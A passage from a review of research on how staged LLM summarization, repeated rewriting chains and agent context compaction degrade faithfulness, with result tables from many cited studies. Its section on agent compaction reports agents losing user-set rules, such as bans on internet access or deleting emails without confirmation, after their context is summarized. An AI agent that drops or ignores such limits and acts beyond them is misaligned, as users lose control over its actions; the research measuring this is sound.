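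HAMLET's figure also looks better than Kim and colleagues' F1 of 0.58 partly because errors are more common in HAMLET, where GPT-4o judged over 40% of the sentences unfaithful. When errors are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of what a checker flags, which lowers its F1. Only 69 of Kim and colleagues' 723 claims were unfaithful. A checker that judged 91.6% of faithful claims and 91.6% of unfaithful ones correctly would catch about 63 of those 69, but it would also flag about 55 of the 654 faithful claims. Its precision would be 53% and its F1 only 0.68.

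That high error rate may be partly an artifact, because a checker with access to only one chunk could wrongly reject a sentence that is true of the book but draws on a different chapter. Sentences that matched none of the listed key facts were judged faithful least often, only 27% of the time in answers to questions about the plot. Deng and colleagues interpret this as invention by the models. They may well be right, but true material from elsewhere in the novel would look much the same to such a checker.

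The standard of comparison also differs. Deng and colleagues' three experts settled their disagreements by discussion, as the researchers did in one of Subbiah and colleagues' three rounds. In that round, the researchers missed errors that were found in the other two. HAMLET therefore shows that GPT-4o can closely reproduce careful expert judgments about a short passage, but the experts may have missed errors, and the method may not work on a summary of a whole novel.

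### Following a claim down the tree

Wu and colleagues pointed out that a person can trace a statement back through a summary tree to the book. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses a model to do this and find the right passages for each claim in the final summary. The model first looks for sentences that support or conflict with the claim in the summaries that went into the last merge. It gives a provisional verdict, then moves to the inputs of the summaries where it found evidence, and continues down to the book. If it judges the claim unsupported, it widens the search to the inputs of everything it has just examined. After a set number of unsupported verdicts in a row, it stops and rejects the claim.

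Metropolitansky and Larson rebuilt the merged summaries of 22 of the books Kim and colleagues used, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and saved every intermediate text. Of the 734 claims they extracted, 14% were not fully supported by the books. They reused a "faithful" verdict from the original annotations for 48% of the claims, so any errors those annotators missed could carry over.

| Checking method | Unsupported claims found | Flagged claims that were unsupported |
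|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book | 17.7% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o with 15 retrieved passages | 69.8% | 39.6% |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, stopping after one unsupported verdict | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, stopping after three in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% |

The last row corresponds to an F1 of 0.73, better than Claude 3 Opus's 0.58, although the claims are different and partly supported ones now count as errors. The two whole-book checkers also used different models from VeriTrail's, so the differences in the table overstate the benefit of following the tree. Retrieval with GPT-4o, the fairer comparison, found about as many unsupported claims as the slower version of VeriTrail but raised many more false alarms.

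The trail can also indicate where an error entered. Suppose the final summary has Dennis drowning in the ferry accident. If a height-1 summary supports this but none of the leaf summaries beneath it do, a merge step probably introduced the error. If a leaf summary supports it but the chunk doesn't, the model misread the book. Counting errors by stage would give much better evidence about merging than the overall percentages in FABLES. The count would still depend on the checker, which misses some errors and can give a wrong verdict partway down the trail.

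Metropolitansky and Larson's method requires the intermediate texts, so it can't trace a one-pass summary back to the book in the same way. If a comparison used the method only on the staged summaries, it would catch errors at different rates in the two kinds of summary, and the staged ones might look worse just because their errors were easier to find.

### Newer tests and a missing study

More recent tests of claim checking mostly use claims that people or models wrote for the purpose. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha, a collection of claims about recent novels. Its project page describes 1,001 pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim that differ only slightly. In one pair, the claims differ on whether a character can work out what kind of portal a key opens. A model gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25%, and a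 model that always answers "true" scores zero. *CLIPPER* (2025) uses the same scoring for claims about 479 older books from Project Gutenberg, averaging 90,000 tokens each.

Paired scoring solves the problem that made plain accuracy misleading for FABLES. But claims written to be subtly false may differ from the mistakes summarizers make, and a high paired score wouldn't show how often a checker wrongly flags claims when nine in ten are true.

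Other datasets have less reliable labels. *LC-Eval* (2025) had GPT-4o summarize books in 4,000-token chunks, continuing each time from its summaries of the earlier chunks, and then write true and false claims from the result. If GPT-4o misread the book, a false claim could be labeled true, and a checker that correctly rejected it would be marked wrong.

There appear to be no published results for the leading models of 2026 on Kim and colleagues' claims. Claude 3 Opus's F1 of 0.58 dates from early 2024, and current models may do much better. Testing them would be fairly simple, because the claims and labels are public and only the books would have to be bought. But newer models may have trained on those books, so a test with new books and readers would be more reliable. Subbiah and colleagues' results suggest having several people check each summary in different ways.

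There also seems to be no study in which people checked incrementally updated book summaries for faithfulness. *BookAsSumQA* includes both incremental updating and hierarchical merging but scores them by automatic question answering. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) includes human evaluation, but only of different versions of merging. Chang and colleagues showed that GPT-4's running summaries confused readers more often than its merged ones did, but it is still unknown whether they also contained more false statements.

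## Controlled comparisons of trees, running summaries and single calls

The readers' verdicts in FABLES couldn't isolate the effect of merging, because chunk size varied with the model. A cleaner test has one model summarize the same texts in different ways. GPT-4o summarized texts of a few thousand words most faithfully when it read each text in a single call, while Llama 3.1 scored better on whole novels with hierarchical merging. The two groups of researchers measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

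### Short texts

*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of summarizing a text with GPT-4o: a single call, hierarchical merging and incremental updating. It used 100 examples from each of five datasets, two of scientific papers split into five sections, one of research abstracts in sets of five, and two of news articles in sets of five or ten. The average input length ranged from 800 words for the abstracts to 7,600 for the sets of ten articles. The single-call and updating prompts specified the same number of sentences, so summary length shouldn't explain much of the difference between those two methods.

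Wan and colleagues measured faithfulness with MiniCheck, a small model that judges whether a document supports a sentence. They scored each summary sentence against every document or section, kept each sentence's highest score, and averaged those scores over the summary.

A single call produced more faithful summaries than merging or updating on all five datasets. Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarize the documents in every possible order and then combine the results. The combined summaries were still less faithful than those from one call. Missing context at the leaves can't have been the cause, because each initial summary drew on the whole text. This suggests that combining summaries itself makes them somewhat less faithful.

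When updating a summary, GPT-4o also tended either to keep the existing text, which stayed faithful to the first document, or to concentrate on the last document. The documents in the middle fared worst, perhaps because repeating the old summary is an easy way to respond to an update prompt. If each update had dropped facts at random, the first document should have fared worst.

The scores are only a rough guide to faithfulness. On summaries that people had already labeled, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 63.3%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o did little better as a judge, at 64.1%. Averages over 100 examples can still reveal real differences if the metric makes similar mistakes on every kind of summary, but it may not. Like the single-chunk checker that Deng and colleagues used, MiniCheck can reject a true sentence that combines facts from two places, and merge steps may well produce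 more sentences like that. Wan and colleagues also say they didn't tune their prompts rigorously.

The bigger limitation is that the inputs were short. Even the sets of ten articles come to only about 10,000 tokens, less than a tenth of GPT-4o's context window, so splitting them had little to offer. However, on most datasets GPT-4o's single-call summaries were less faithful to documents in the middle than to those at the beginning or end. Telling the model which part to focus on helped moderately. Wan and colleagues also studied a collection with about 88,000 words per example, but they reused existing summaries for it and did not compare procedures.

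### Novels and court records

Ou and Lapata used much longer texts in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They collected 194 novels published after 2022, averaging 133,000 tokens, and 151 sets of American court documents, averaging 156,000. Every text had at least 100,000 tokens. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, summarized each one. For merging, they split the texts into chunks of 8,000 tokens, or about 17 leaf summaries for an average novel. For the single call, they cut off whatever didn't fit in the model's 128,000-token window.

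Their most informative metric, PRISMA, compares a model's summary with an expert's. GPT-4o-mini splits both into atomic claims. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the expert's summary supports, and recall is the share of the expert's claims that the model's summary supports. PRISMA combines the two as an F1 score does. With the 70B model, summaries of the novels scored 35.2 with a single call and 42.2 with merging.

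Truncation probably explains some of this gap, since a model can't report an ending it never received. But the average novel was only a few percent longer than the window, so many of the novels must have fit whole or lost only their last chapter or two. If truncation were the main cause, merging should have helped the court documents more, because they exceeded the window by about 20% on average. It helped them about as much as it helped the novels, raising their score from 41.5 to 48.2.

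### Passing source text up the tree

Ou and Lapata also tested whether merging works better when the merge steps receive passages from the source, which could let them correct errors and restore lost details. They chose these passages in three ways. Extract uses a separate model, trained to find the most important sentences, to pick up to 20 from each chunk. Retrieve splits the chunk into passages of about 100 tokens and uses the leaf summary as a query to find the closest matches. In Cite, the summarizing model labels each sentence of its summary with the passage it came from, and the program keeps the most cited passages.

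The chosen passages then go up the tree. They either replace the summaries, so that merge steps take only the book's own words as input, or support them. In the second case, the prompt tells the model to take the gist from the summaries and use the passages only for proofreading.

Either way, access to the source is limited, because the passages are about as long as the summaries they accompany and each level chooses from those the level below passed on. A merge step can check a detail only if an earlier step selected the passage containing it.

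The table shows the 70B model's results on novels. AlignScore, in the last column, measures how well a summary agrees with the source text, without using the expert's summary.

| Procedure | Precision | Recall | PRISMA | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, truncated text | 55.8 | 25.8 | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Plain merging | 59.4 | 32.7 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Extract, as support | 57.2 | 37.9 | 45.6 | 58.5 |
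| Retrieve, as support | 60.6 | 34.9 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Cite, as support | 52.7 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 57.0 |
| Extract, as replacement | 45.1 | 15.9 | 23.5 | 59.7 |
| Retrieve, as replacement | 40.7 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| Cite, as replacement | 21.5 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 78.4 |

Supporting passages helped when Extract or Retrieve chose them. Cite did worse than plain merging, apparently because writing citations interferes with summarizing. When the model had to cite passages but the merge steps never saw them, PRISMA fell to 38.8, and adding the passages recovered two points.

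With Extract, the whole gain over plain merging came from recall, and precision fell slightly. If the passages were mainly helping the model catch errors, we would expect precision to rise. The extracting model had learned from summaries of other books which sentences tend to matter, so it may have helped mostly by giving the merge steps another signal of what to include. Retrieve raised both precision and recall by one or two points each. This is an encouraging result for giving the model access to the source text, but the evidence that such access makes summaries more truthful is weak.

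Replacing the summaries with retrieved passages clearly failed on PRISMA. Ou and Lapata found that the resulting texts dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. A summary covers several events in the space a novel usually takes to describe one. Increasing the input limit for each merge step from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the 8B model's score with Retrieve from 23.3 to 27.9, still below the 38.4 it scored when the retrieved passages supported summaries.

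### Why the metrics disagree

The procedure with the best AlignScore in the table (78.4) has the worst PRISMA score (21.8). AlignScore processes a long source in pieces, so even a trivial sentence will easily match one of the pieces if it is copied almost word for word from the book. A true sentence that condenses three chapters may not match any of them. A summary made of fragments of dialogue can therefore score very well.

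PRISMA has nearly the opposite fault. If a summary mentions a real event that the expert left out, the claim lowers its precision just as an invented event would. Precision therefore partly measures whether the model and the expert agree about what is important, and a precision of 59% does not mean that 41% of the claims are false.

A model can also misread source passages taken out of context. According to one summary of the romance novel *Things We Hide from the Light*, made by replacing summaries with extracted sentences, the hero, police chief Nash Morgan, "posed a significant threat to women everywhere", presumably because the model took a joke about his looks literally. Later in the summary, a security team guards people against both Nash and the actual villain.

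### One novel checked by hand

Ou and Lapata checked every claim in five of the 70B model's summaries of that novel against the book. They counted a claim as correct only if the book supported every part of it.

| Procedure | Correct claims | Claims checked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract, as support | 24 | 33 | 72.7% |
| Single call | 15 | 25 | 60.0% |
| Merging with citations | 12 | 20 | 60.0% |
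| Plain merging | 26 | 44 | 59.1% |
| Extract, as replacement | 21 | 43 | 48.8% |

Extract's 13.6-point lead over plain merging comes from one summary of one book by each method. Even if the claims were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a fifth of the time. Errors in a summary tend to cluster, so the true probability is likely higher.

The single call and plain merging produced almost the same share of correct claims, but the merged summary contained 26 and the single-call summary only 15. The merged summary was longer and included the heroine's kidnapping, her rescue and the wedding. The single-call summary never explains how the story ends, and it closes with praise for a plot that keeps readers guessing. Two of its ten rejected claims were general remarks of this kind rather than mistakes about events.

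The version with citations seems to have a visible seam. It describes a Halloween party at which the heroine, Lina, meets an old friend. Several paragraphs later it describes a Halloween party again, now calling her Angelina, and it stops at a dinner date well before the climax. A reader would notice the problem at once, but a claim-by-claim check would barely detect it because both names are correct and most of the individual claims are true.

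### Comparing the two studies on similar metrics

MiniCheck, which Wan and colleagues used, is more like AlignScore than PRISMA, because MiniCheck and AlignScore both compare a summary with its source and ignore what the summary leaves out. Ou and Lapata reported AlignScore and PRISMA scores for both model sizes and both kinds of text, so readers can compare a single call with plain merging on each metric.

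| Texts and model | AlignScore, single call | AlignScore, merging | PRISMA, single call | PRISMA, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, 70B | 57.9 | 57.8 | 35.2 | 42.2 |
| Novels, 8B | 60.7 | 55.8 | 33.2 | 37.8 |
| Court documents, 70B | 77.6 | 76.3 | 41.5 | 48.2 |
| Court documents, 8B | 79.3 | 72.9 | 42.7 | 45.5 |

Merging scores higher in every comparison on PRISMA but in none on AlignScore. On a third metric, SummaC, which also compares summaries with the source, the two procedures always score within a point of each other. So on the kind of metric Wan and colleagues used, Ou and Lapata's results don't contradict theirs. Merging helped Llama cover more of a long text, but there is no sign that it made individual statements more reliable, and it may have made them less reliable with the smaller model.

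The better coverage may also be partly due to length. Wan and colleagues fixed the number of sentences, while Ou and Lapata let the model decide how much to write. If merged summaries were usually longer, as in the hand-checked example, their recall was higher partly because they contained more. It is hard to tell how much of the seven-point gain would remain at equal length.

The studies also used different models and text lengths. GPT-4o summarized texts of a few thousand words, which it could easily handle, while Llama 3.1 summarized texts at the limit of its context window. Merging should help more in the second case, but because the model and the text length both changed, the two studies can't show which matters more.

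### Merging against updating

Chang and colleagues found that merging separate summaries gave more coherent results than updating a running summary when chunks were short, but not when Claude 2 used very long chunks. Two later comparisons also found that combining separate results worked better than revising a running one.

*BookAsSumQA* tests how well summaries help a model answer questions. It uses 300-token summaries of 30 public-domain books, written from the angle of 14 genres, such as romance or mystery. GPT-4o-mini extracts a network of characters and events from each book and uses it to write the questions. Answers score higher the more they overlap with the expected ones.

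Merging was slightly ahead of updating with both models tested. With GPT-4o-mini, the overall scores were 22.5 and 21.9. The comparison by length is more interesting:

| Length of book | Merging | Updating | Retrieval from the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 words | 25.7 | 24.8 | 22.1 |
| 90,000 to 110,000 words | 22.0 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| Over 200,000 words | 20.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

Updating trails by 0.9 points on the short books and 0.6 on the long ones, although the longest books need at least ten times as many updates as the shortest. There is therefore no sign that every update does further damage. This is consistent with a running summary settling into a steady state, but the differences are small and the metric is crude. The books are also famous classics, so a model may sometimes answer from memory.

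Retrieval, in which the model writes the summary from passages found by searching the book, was well behind on the shorter books but caught up on the longer ones. Summaries made in stages seem to lose their advantage as the text grows, although 300 tokens is very little space to summarize a 200,000-word novel by any method.

The other comparison concerns book reviewing. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) had models rate 150 recent novels and compared the ratings with those of Goodreads readers. In one method, the model rated each chapter separately and a program averaged the scores. In another, the model revised a single review and score after every chapter. In a third, the model built a running summary of the whole book, covering its plot and characters, and rated the book from that summary and a few excerpts.

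Yang and Jin measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of books the model and the readers put in the same order. It runs from −100 for complete disagreement to 100 for complete agreement. GPT-4o scored 15.2 with averaged chapters, 13.4 from the summary and 10.9 with updating. A score of 15.2 means the model ordered about 58% of pairs as readers did, so none of these methods matched readers' rankings well. Averaging beat updating with all six models. Yang and Jin attribute this to updating's harder instructions and to inconsistencies that accumulate over many updates.

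The result is limited evidence about merge steps. Averaging chapter scores involves no rewriting and partly cancels out random errors, but a merge step can't average two different accounts of who committed a murder.

Yang and Jin also had GPT-4o rate whole books in a single call, using only books that fit in its 128,000-token window. The correlation was just 5.5, and the reviews were often generic. GPT-4o did better from a short running summary than from the full novel, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the sets of books differ. The quality of the summary hardly seemed to matter, since ratings based on summaries by the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini were about as good. A running summary can evidently be good enough for judging a novel but too unreliable for someone who wants to know what happens in it.

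### Running summaries with separate fields

Updating a running summary might work better if the model didn't have to rewrite all of it each time. *Enhancing Incremental Summarization with Structured Representations* (Hwang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the running text with labeled fields for characters, events, background, motivations and objectives. In the full method, the model summarizes each new chunk in this format, then decides which existing entries to change and which new ones to add. A program makes only those edits, so an entry about a character's childhood would stay unchanged until the model decided that a later chapter required a change.

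They tested this with two of Google's Gemini models on the books Chang and colleagues collected, using 2,000-token chunks and a memory of at most 1,000 tokens. The larger model's BooookScore rose from 51.9 with plain text to 61.7 when it rewrote all the fields at each step, and to 63.1 when it edited them selectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from the format rather than from selective editing.

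A second test shows more directly what plain-text updating loses. Each example has seven paragraphs about one subject and a list of the facts that a summary should contain.

| Procedure, larger Gemini model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text updating, after the first paragraph | 77.3 | 70.0 |
| Plain-text updating, after the last paragraph | 76.6 | 45.2 |
| Selective editing of fields, after the last paragraph | 92.6 | 78.0 |
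| Single call with all seven paragraphs, plain text | 86.2 | 42.7 |

Over the updates, recall fell by 25 points and precision hardly moved, so the running summary lost facts without becoming noticeably less accurate. The single call was more precise but covered no more, which shows that a model can leave out a great deal even when given the full text. With the smaller Gemini model, recall was 26.8 after the final update, compared with 40.4 for a single call.

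Some of the benefit of the fields came from extra space. In this test the structured memory averaged 604 tokens and the plain text averaged 269. But the structured version still did better when Hwang and colleagues limited both to a few hundred tokens.

On books, the structured memory also had the drawback of keeping trivial entries, because it preserves entries by default. One summary lists Katie, Angela, Rachel and Mira among the people who helped a family, along with a therapy dog called Lola. BooookScore does not compare summaries with the source, so this experiment does not show whether the book summaries became more faithful.

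### Models that can hold a whole book

The evidence that staging helps models with large context windows comes mostly from models released in 2024. Xu and colleagues tested several of these models on six tasks, including summarization, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They report that when the input was long, weaker models working on chunks often beat a single call to a stronger model such as GPT-4o. When the task was to look up values in a long list, most models' accuracy dropped quickly once the input exceeded a few tens of thousands of tokens.

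*NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) reports much better scores for a staged system than for single calls. The system rewrites dialogue as ordinary prose, summarizes the text in chunks, and then repeatedly compresses the joined summaries until they are close to a target length. On novels from BookSum, it scored 70.7 on BERTScore, which measures how close a summary is in meaning to a human-written one, while a single call to the same model scored 46.4. But the single-call score comes from an earlier study, and the books average nearly 159,000 tokens, so they may not have fit in the model's context window.

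Kim and Kim's test on film scripts is fairer because the scripts average only 40,000 tokens and fit in one prompt. A single call to Mistral Large scored 54.8. Rewriting the dialogue first raised this to 57.3, summarizing in chunks raised it to 62.1, and compressing the result raised it to 65.7. So dividing up the text helped even when all of it fit. However, Kim and Kim set a target length for the staged summaries, and a summary about as long as the human one is more likely to resemble it. The score also measures resemblance rather than faithfulness, so a summary that gets the characters right but names the wrong murderer would lose very little.

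It is also uncertain how quickly single calls get worse with length. For four commercial models, Wei and colleagues found that overlap with expert summaries fell by 24% to 33% as excerpts from Chinese novels grew from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. However, the expert summaries grew only from at most 500 words to 600, so the models had to choose from far more events for nearly the same space. Overlap would therefore have fallen even if the models had processed the text perfectly. On BERTScore, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 65.1 at both lengths.

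More recent research has tended to study only single calls. Hicke and colleagues had models including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro summarize novels of up to 488,000 tokens in one call, but did not compare the results with staged summaries. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* also used only single calls when it gave models the text, and it found some weaknesses that a tree might fix. Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete, although the model had not reached its output limit. For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has close to half a million words, the judges in some pairings strongly preferred summaries written from memory to those written from the text. The summaries from memory may have benefited from published study guides, but a model that read the whole book well should at least have matched them.

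A tree guarantees that the model reads every chapter closely in at least one call, which should help with gaps like these. It also requires many more calls, and how much they reduce accuracy depends on the model. *LongNovel* tests models on a related task, checking summaries of novels for false statements. The checker goes through a summary in segments and accepts it only if every segment passes, so each extra call is another chance to reject a true summary. DeepSeek-V3 kept improving as the segments got longer and the calls fewer. GPT-5.2, which made fewer mistakes per call, did best with shorter segments than DeepSeek-V3 did.

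Better models should therefore make both trees and single calls more reliable. If a book fits in the context window, a single call now seems a sensible default when the priority is getting each statement right, and a tree is worth trying if the summary leaves out important episodes. This advice rests largely on tests of two-year-old models, scored with metrics that often fail to detect when a summary gets the ending wrong.

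## Experiments that pass text through repeated rewriting

Evaluating only the finished summary of a book can't show whether the third rewriting did more damage than the first. Wu and colleagues' labelers found summaries higher in the tree less coherent, but the paper gives no numbers. To measure how damage grows with depth, researchers have to check the text after every step. Few of the experiments that do this use books, and nearly all use chains, in which each step rewrites one text, whereas a merge step in a tree combines several.

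### People shortening medical abstracts

The cleanest design used people instead of models. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019), crowd workers summarized 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One worker shortened an abstract of about 2,000 characters to 1,000. A second worker, who saw only that summary, shortened it to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and 64 characters. Each abstract went through eight of these chains. As a control, workers also wrote eight summaries of each length directly from each abstract.

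This control separates the loss caused by summarizing in stages from the loss caused by compression, because both kinds of summary have the same length but only the chained ones pass through intermediate versions. The comparison starts at 500 characters because the first step is the same task in both conditions.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tracked key phrases and facts through the chains. A program can search for the key phrases, such as "coffee" or "mortality". The facts were written as short statements, and three workers judged whether a summary captured each one fully, captured it partly, missed it or contradicted it. The researchers then reviewed these judgments.

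The chained summaries kept fewer key phrases at every length and captured fewer facts in full. The gap was widest for a study's outcomes and its conclusion. For conclusions, it is more than 15 percentage points in the paper's results section but about 25 in its introduction. Contradictions were also more common in the chained summaries, increasingly so as the summaries got shorter.

Staging also changed what the summaries were about. Among the facts that 64-character summaries captured in full, conclusions made up 13% in the control group and 4% in the chains. Facts about the participants made up 14% in the control group and 29% in the chains. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers died at a higher rate, but that the association reversed after adjusting for smoking and other factors. Each summary in the chain had less room for the reversal, and the last one contradicted the study's conclusion.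 A worker shortening someone else's 125-character summary without seeing the abstract may have no way to tell that the adjustment is the point of the study.

A good intermediate summary could help, however. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked separately at chained summaries written from the intermediate summaries that had kept the most facts. These did about as well as the controls or better on most types of fact, though not on the conclusion. They suggest that a layperson may find a clear short text easier to summarize than an abstract full of jargon. The comparison favors the chains, because it compares a summary written from the best of eight intermediate summaries with an average control. The result still fits the earlier point that processing can make information easier to use.

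As the chain went on, a key phrase in one summary became more likely to survive into the next, but a fact became less likely to. The rise for key phrases would be expected if the easily dropped ones go first. The fall for facts may have little to do with staging, because facts also survived less often in the shorter control summaries. A 125-character summary probably has no padding left to cut, unlike a 1,000-character one.

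### Translation and rephrasing chains

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran much longer chains with small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of them, the models translated an English text of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. The text didn't have to get shorter, so compression loss plays no part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged factuality, measured as the share of claims in the latest English version that the original supported. A version that only left things out would score well, so the measure is closer to the corruption rate e in the simple model of accumulation than to the retention rate r.

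In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten translations into Thai and back, the story had a bus receiving a $50,000 fine. After 100, it had a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. The text stayed readable, but the people and vehicles swapped roles, much as characters do in faulty book summaries.

There were three designs:

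- **One model and one other language.** Distortion built up slowly through French, German and Dutch, and faster through Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai. Mohamed and colleagues report average slopes, which can't be losses per round trip, since some would take the score far below zero within 100 trips. As a ranking they are still useful. On news stories, factuality fell over four times as steeply through Thai as through French with Llama 3.1, and over five times as steeply with Mistral.
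- **Two models sharing the work.** Through French, mixing Llama and Mistral made the distortion slightly worse. Through Thai, the mixture did better than Mistral alone and worse than Llama alone.
- **Several languages and models.** With French and Thai in each round trip and two models, only 6.3% of claims were still supported after ten trips. Adding Chinese and German lowered this to 5.4%, while adding a third model instead raised it to 7.5%. All three versions ended at about 4% after 100 trips.

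Part of the effect of complexity is due to length. A round trip through four languages takes five translations, compared with two for French alone, so after ten trips the text has been translated 50 times rather than 20.

Stricter prompts and a lower temperature both reduced the damage. Prompts that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details preserved more of the facts. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made a larger qualitative difference. When text was translated into French and back at a temperature near zero, factuality dipped in the first two round trips and then stayed level, but at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. This is probably because a nearly deterministic model, once it gets back the same English text, will keep repeating it. Neither measure transfers fully to book summaries, because a summarizer has to omit details and a running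 summary receives a new chunk at every step, so it can't settle into repeating itself.

In a smaller test, the models rephrased 30 news stories in English 100 times. Factuality fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the end. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran similar chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* and looked for "attractor states", which texts drift toward and then tend to stay in. They found stronger attractors for toxicity than for length, but they tracked general properties of the text rather than its facts.

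### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Stronger models also damage text when the task doesn't require shortening it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents of a few thousand tokens from 52 fields of work. In each round trip, a model made an edit and then reversed it, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them. A perfect model would return the original document, so a program could score the result by comparing it with the original.

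After ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6's 73.1% and GPT-5.4's 71.5%. The averages fell smoothly, but about 80% of the total loss came from sudden failures that lowered a document's score by at least ten points in a single round trip. In other rounds, the document stayed nearly intact. The simple model of small, independent losses therefore fits the average much better than it fits any one document. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which is worse for faithfulness because readers see no gap.

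The loss slowed in a longer run, where GPT-5.4's documents scored 79.7% after five round trips, 66.2% after 25 and 58.7% after 50. They lost an average of over 4% of their remaining score per round trip in the first five and about 0.5% in the last 25.

Some of this slowing probably occurs because documents differ and the fragile ones fail first, as in Zhao's argument about mixtures of tasks. In the main experiment, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had a sudden failure in the first round trip. Among runs that had avoided one for seven round trips, only about 5% failed in each of the next three. Another possible reason is that most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so the later rounds repeated earlier ones.

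### Repeated compaction in AI agents

AI agents also rewrite text repeatedly through compaction, their counterpart of incremental updating. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps. An agent may compact its context dozens of times in one task, which gives researchers a series of summaries to inspect in turn.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested repeated summarization (compaction) with agents that had to rebuild a computer program from scratch. The first message set three rules: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. Another model checked each summary for these rules. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth, 2.41 by the fifteenth and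 2.65 by the thirtieth. Salle and colleagues compare the process to Chang and colleagues' running book summaries.

The curve pools models that behave very differently, so its rise may not come entirely from steady erosion. When the researchers forced compaction most often, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. Across all its summaries, Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while Opus left out 0.51. The later points on the curve therefore come mostly from models that omit more rules. This difference between models can't easily explain the whole rise, however. If each model always dropped the same number of rules and supplied a third of the runs, an average of about 1.67 rules would already have been missing after the first compaction.

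The agents did the task almost as well after losing the rules. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to scores. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agents being able to reread their files on disk, whereas the rules existed only in the context. The files act as a form of source access. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation, in which later compactions hurt performance on search tasks but improved it on coding tasks.

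Making the source available isn't enough, though. In one variant, Salle and colleagues saved the entire old context to a file and told the agent where it was, but this brought no clear improvement for any model. On a test of replicating research papers, Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Compaction also dropped some kinds of information more than others. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their limits on what to touch. The summaries kept what the agent needed for its next step. A book summarizer could similarly keep what advances the current chapter and drop a clue that matters later.

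Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested how well 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries, survived three successive compactions of a conversation. After the first compaction 91% survived, after the second 62%, and after the third 46%. But total compression also rose, from 9-fold to 17-fold to 31-fold, and the experiment had no control that compressed the original 31-fold in one step. It therefore can't distinguish loss caused by repeated rewriting from loss caused by compression, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues separated. Zahn and Chana also propose a rival way of storing facts, so they had some interest in showing that compaction performs poorly.

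A single compaction can do more damage than all three of theirs. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in long conversations. After one compaction, typically of about 100,000 tokens, an average of only 17% of the instructions remained. With 10,000 tokens of input, retention reached about 90% in one of the settings. The summaries were about the same length, so the longer conversations were compressed roughly ten times as much. Compacting earlier would reduce the loss at each step, but the agent would have to compact more often.

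At the other extreme, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied data-analysis agents that rewrite their working memory at every step. In one set of tasks, most models kept 92% to 100% of their computed values after every rewrite. Unlike most details in a novel, computed values are easy to copy exactly and clearly useful for the rest of the task.

In *ConCise* (2026), a system for answering questions over several rounds of search, the model adds its conclusions from each round to a list and never rewrites them. The paper argues from information theory that a running summary steadily loses early facts as later rounds overwrite it. The data processing inequality supports only part of this claim, because it doesn't imply that every rewrite loses information, and it gives no rate of loss.

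### Does the loss per step stay level?

Under the constant-rate model, a document that scores 94.3% after one round trip should score 0.943^10, or about 56%, after ten. The table shows the same calculation for several chains, each starting from its earliest available measurement. The percentages measure different things in different rows, so they are useful mainly for comparisons within a row.

| Chain | Early measurement | Prediction at a constant rate | Later measurement |
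|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% after 1 round trip | 72% after 10 | 80.9% |
| Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 94.3% after 1 round trip | 56% after 10 | 71.5% |
| Mohamed and colleagues, French and Thai, two models | 6.3% after 10 round trips | almost 0% after 100 | 4% |
| Salle and colleagues, rules kept, all models | 69% after 1 compaction | 3% after 10 | 36% |
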